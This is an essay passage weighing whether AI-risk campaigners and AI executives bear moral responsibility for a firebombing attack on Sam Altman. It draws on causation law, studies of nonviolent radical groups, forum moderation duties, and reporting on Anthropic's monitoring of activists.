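Defenders of the campaign groups often say that only the attacker is responsible because he chose to attack. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made a legal version of this argument in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that we usually trace a harm back to the last free, deliberate and informed act that produced it, and no further. If one man lights a fire in a forest and another deliberately pours petrol on it, then on this view the second man caused the forest to burn down.

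Britain's highest court took this view in *R v Kennedy* (2007). Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The judges ruled that Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter, because the dead man was an adult who had freely chosen to inject the drug. A speaker who warns that AI is dangerous has a much less direct connection to a firebombing than Kennedy had to that death.

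But another person's free choice doesn't always end responsibility. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English decorator working alone in a customer's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole the jewellery. The decorator had to pay for the loss because he had a duty to guard against theft. Critics can argue that campaigners who recruit frightened young people online have taken on a similar duty. This seems reasonable for a group's own forum, where moderators can see what people write, but much less reasonable for a book with hundreds of thousands of readers whom the author will never meet.

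Hart and Honoré's rule applies only to free and informed choices, and a man in acute psychosis may not be making one. In the Altman case, if Moreno-Gama was psychotic, as his lawyer says, his decision would do less to break the causal link between earlier events and the attack. But his illness would also make the attack harder to foresee, and make it more likely that he would have become dangerous even if he had never heard about AI.

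The rule is about whom to hold responsible for an attack, not what contributed to it. The attacker's choice to act is a good reason to punish him, but, as the Rwandan radio studies suggest, it is no evidence that the message had no effect.

### When is a speaker to blame?

Campaigners who obey the law can still share moral responsibility for an attack. Whether they do depends on what they could foresee, whether they had good reason to give their warning, how they worded it and what they did to prevent violence.

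Weiss-Blatt thinks campaigners could foresee the danger. "The warning signs were there all along," she told Goldman, citing the lockdown of OpenAI's offices in November 2025. Campaigners might have dismissed the danger as far-fetched in 2023, but by December 2025 they couldn't, and after April 2026 nobody could. But foreseeing that some unknown listener may turn violent is different from knowing that a particular man is about to. A newspaper that exposes an abusive priest can foresee that some reader may attack him. Few people would say it should keep quiet, though most would say it shouldn't print where he lives. People who can foresee violence have a duty to take care in what they say, but only in extreme cases do they have a duty to say nothing.

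The duty is heavier if the warning is false. Someone who truthfully reports that a factory is poisoning the water is hardly to blame when a stranger throws a brick at its owner, but someone who made the story up is to blame. Nobody can yet show whether predictions of extinction are true, so it is fairer to judge speakers by whether their confidence matches their evidence. Someone who calls extinction nearly certain needs a much better argument than someone who calls it possible. A speaker who has argued the case honestly for years and answers objections meets this standard better than a sponsored video creator who doesn't believe the script.

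The warning must also be necessary. Campaigners for a treaty need voters' support, so they have to tell the public that AI might kill everyone. But calling Altman a murderer doesn't make a treaty any more likely. Campaigners lose almost nothing by dropping such accusations, so those who keep making them have little excuse.

PauseAI has a good record on precautions. It banned violence, expelled people over illegal protest, offered members lawful work and condemned the attack. Tan's allegation about the deleted post would count against the group if true. On the public evidence, PauseAI bears little or no moral responsibility for what Moreno-Gama allegedly did.

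Stop AI's leaders did worse in 2024 and 2025, when they used language that made violence sound justified and were slow to remove the man responsible for some of that language. This was reckless, even though nothing connects it to the firebombing. People can deserve blame for taking a risk even if no harm results, as a drunk driver does who gets home safely.

Yudkowsky is harder to judge. He has told readers at length not to use violence, and he appears to fully believe his warning. But he also speaks with great certainty to a huge audience that he knows includes unstable people. If his certainty is justified, keeping quiet would be far worse. If it isn't, he has frightened people more than the evidence justifies and would bear some responsibility for the results, even though he never wanted them.

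### The same test for executives

Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers" for the attack on Sam Altman, but Altman has issued some of the same warnings. In 2015 he joked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and that there would be great companies in the meantime. In 2023 he, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war. A listener might well find these warnings more alarming than anything PauseAI has published, since these men know the technology and have a commercial reason to play the danger down.

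In August 2026, Anthropic's head, Amodei, wrote that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem but that he didn't think warnings from AI leaders were the main cause, The American Prospect reported. He blamed "a crisis of trust" in which ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He was writing about AI's unpopularity rather than violence, but campaigners such as PauseAI could give much the same answer to their critics, and it would be odd to accept it only from him.

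Executives could foresee the danger of violence at least as well as campaigners could, because they receive the threats. Their wording is less inflammatory, since they seldom accuse anyone of murder. But they have less need to make alarming statements, because the head of an AI company can slow down his own part of the work tomorrow, while a campaigner has to persuade the public before anything changes. Executives reply that a rival would overtake them, which may be true. Even so, telling frightened people "I might be building something that kills you, and I can't stop" gives them both someone to blame and a reason to despair of peaceful remedies.

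An executive who warns of extinction because he believes it has the same defence as an honest campaigner, while one who exaggerates to make his product sound powerful has no defence. Either way, a rule that holds PauseAI responsible for Moreno-Gama's beliefs must also apply to Amodei, whose risk estimate Moreno-Gama repeated in his essay.

### Conveyor belt or firewall?

Researchers on Islamism have argued for twenty years about whether nonviolent groups with radical aims lead people to violence. In the mid-2000s, the policy analyst Zeyno Baran called one such group, Hizb ut-Tahrir, a "conveyor belt for terrorists". Hizb ut-Tahrir wants to replace existing governments with a single Islamic state but says it doesn't use violence to do so. Baran argued that it taught members to see the existing order as intolerable, and that some then joined groups willing to attack it.

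The best evidence for her view comes from Britain. Omar Bakri Muhammad, who had led Hizb ut-Tahrir there, left the group in 1996 and built up a more aggressive one, al-Muhajiroun. Its followers included one of the men who murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in London in 2013, and the leader of the London Bridge attack in 2017. But al-Muhajiroun celebrated the hijackers of 11 September 2001, so it is a poor example of a group that forbids violence. Even in al-Muhajiroun, most members don't seem to have become violent. The political scientist Michael Kenney spent years interviewing its activists and found that many grew tired of the group and left.

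According to the firewall view, nonviolent groups compete with violent ones for the same angry people. The political scientist Marc Lynch examined this idea in a 2010 article on the Muslim Brotherhood, the Egyptian movement that seeks an Islamic state mainly through preaching and elections. Some of the best evidence for it comes from jihadists. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote a book attacking the Brotherhood and complained that it lured young men into queuing to vote instead of fighting. He probably would not have attacked the Brotherhood if he had thought it was supplying him with recruits.

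But al-Zawahiri had belonged to the Brotherhood's circle as a teenager and took many of his ideas from Sayyid Qutb, one of its leading writers. Lynch concluded that the Brotherhood could hold people back from al-Qaeda while also spreading the wider outlook that al-Qaeda drew on. Its ability to restrain people also seems to depend on peaceful politics remaining possible. After the Egyptian army overthrew a president from the Brotherhood in 2013 and killed hundreds of his supporters, some younger members took up arms.

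It can be hard to tell whether a group that forbids violence leads people toward it or holds them back. The leaders of a mosque in Brixton, south London, followed a strict form of Islam and argued publicly against al-Qaeda's ideas. Robert Lambert, a police officer who worked with them, considered them among his most effective partners against terrorism. Yet Richard Reid, who tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in 2001, had worshipped there before turning to more extreme preachers. Critics can argue that the mosque first drew him toward extremism, while defenders can reply that he became dangerous only after leaving the people who might have stopped him.

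A simple count of attackers can't settle this. Suppose 10,000 people who fear extinction from AI join a lawful campaign group, and two of them later attack someone. If two in 10,000 is higher than the rate among equally frightened people who never joined, the group may be a conveyor belt:

- If the outside rate is 1 in 10,000, membership appears to have added one attack.
- If the outside rate is 4 in 10,000, membership appears to have prevented two.

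Newspapers would report the same two attackers in both cases. Even comparing members with outsiders could mislead, because people who join a campaign may already be more committed, or more peaceful, than people who don't.

Kirchner's history also fits both views. He moved from PauseAI to Stop AI, where he allegedly talked of abandoning nonviolence, and this looks like a conveyor belt with each group more radical than the last. But Elmore had expelled him from PauseAI, and Stop AI cut ties with him after the alleged assault, so people in both groups tried to hold him back. The Islamist cases suggest that what a group teaches about violence matters more than how radical its aims are. PauseAI's aims are also modest by comparison, since it wants only to stop companies from building one kind of machine.

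In his study of attacks on technology, Lubrano similarly says that even movements that want to dismantle the whole technological system by legal or nonviolent means should not be lumped together with people who want to destroy it by force. He told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups critical of AI.

### Forums, threats and home addresses

Even if campaigners aren't to blame for an attack, they have duties, and the first is to moderate their forums. This is hard because messages can be ambiguous. Four months before the firebombing, Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", which could mean that he was planning an attack or that he wanted people to ring their representatives. A moderator who banned everyone who wrote like this would ban many harmless people.

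Banning people also has a drawback. When Stop AI told Moreno-Gama that talk of violence would get him banned, it kept such talk off its forum but lost track of him. The podcast reporter who asked him privately what he had meant learned far more. Groups could forbid such talk in public and also have someone sensible contact the person who raised it. A volunteer can't treat psychosis, but might notice that someone is getting worse.

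Campaigners should also report specific threats, even when the person is a friend or colleague. Before OpenAI locked down its offices in November 2025, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" there, according to Goldman. Whether or not he meant it, the callers were right to let the police and the company decide what to do.

The easiest duty is not to publish home addresses. An executive's address adds nothing to the argument that his company is dangerous, and protesters can go to the company's offices instead, but the address is very useful to an attacker. Journalists have the same duty, as do supporters of AI who are angry with campaigners such as Elmore and Yudkowsky.

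### Watching the activists

AI companies have good reason to worry about security. On 15 April 2026, five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reported that the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children.

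In September 2026 The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to watch activists. Part of its evidence was an August job advertisement for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats. The advertisement listed activism among those threats, alongside terrorism and crime.

The magazine also found a 2025 podcast in which Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, described how the company had avoided a protest. Samdesk, a firm that sells alerts about breaking events, gave about an hour's warning that the organisers had moved their protest earlier. Anthropic then rerouted an executive, who entered a hotel through a service entrance. Another Anthropic security manager spoke of moving towards "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement".

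The magazine called this a "pre-crime" approach, which goes beyond its evidence. Hisona (2026), in *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance*, points out that nothing in the podcast shows the company investigating individual protesters or reporting them to the police, and that the alert came from Samdesk, not from Claude. Taking an executive through a side door is ordinary security work. The job advertisement is more troubling because it names activism itself as a threat, not just activists who threaten somebody. Anthropic's usage policy bans customers from using its products for predictive policing, so the company evidently understands the objection to it.

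Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, and its statements about threats are the closest it has come to a defence. In July it had told The Wall Street Journal that tracking people of interest helped it catch "escalation patterns early". *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that when the company reported a man who had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei in his sights, a spokesperson said, "This is our safeguards process working as intended". That defends reporting a man who claimed to have a gun and a target, but it does not address the complaint about activists exercising their right to protest.

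Even that case raises doubts about how the process works. The man wrote to Claude on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic told the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday, which was slow if the company believed he was about to kill its staff. Anthropic also refused to give the police the messages, citing its own policy, so officers had to rely on its summary. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company, which could face heavy liability if it kept quiet and a crime followed. But he warned that as AI companies "become more hated", they will feel pressure to report people who shouldn't be targets, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*.

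Lubrano thinks that treating critics as extremists could help create the violence it is meant to prevent. Anti-technology extremists already say that a technological elite uses machines to watch and control everyone, and a company that tracks peaceful protesters gives them another example. The anarchists who set fire to the AI campus in Meudon gave surveillance as one of their reasons. A company that hides from its critics also does nothing to redirect people's anger when an AI system harms them and nobody is clearly responsible. A study Lubrano cites argues that this anger turns towards visible individuals and buildings.

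He recommends that companies assess threats and improve security for leaders and staff, while also talking to peaceful critics about how the technology should develop. He reminded Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after people in power had ignored their concerns. His advice depends on telling peaceful critics from dangerous ones, and an arrest record is a poor way to do it. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested demonstrators at its San Francisco headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). People arrested at a protest have usually shown their faces and given the police their names, which someone planning a firebombing would normally avoid.
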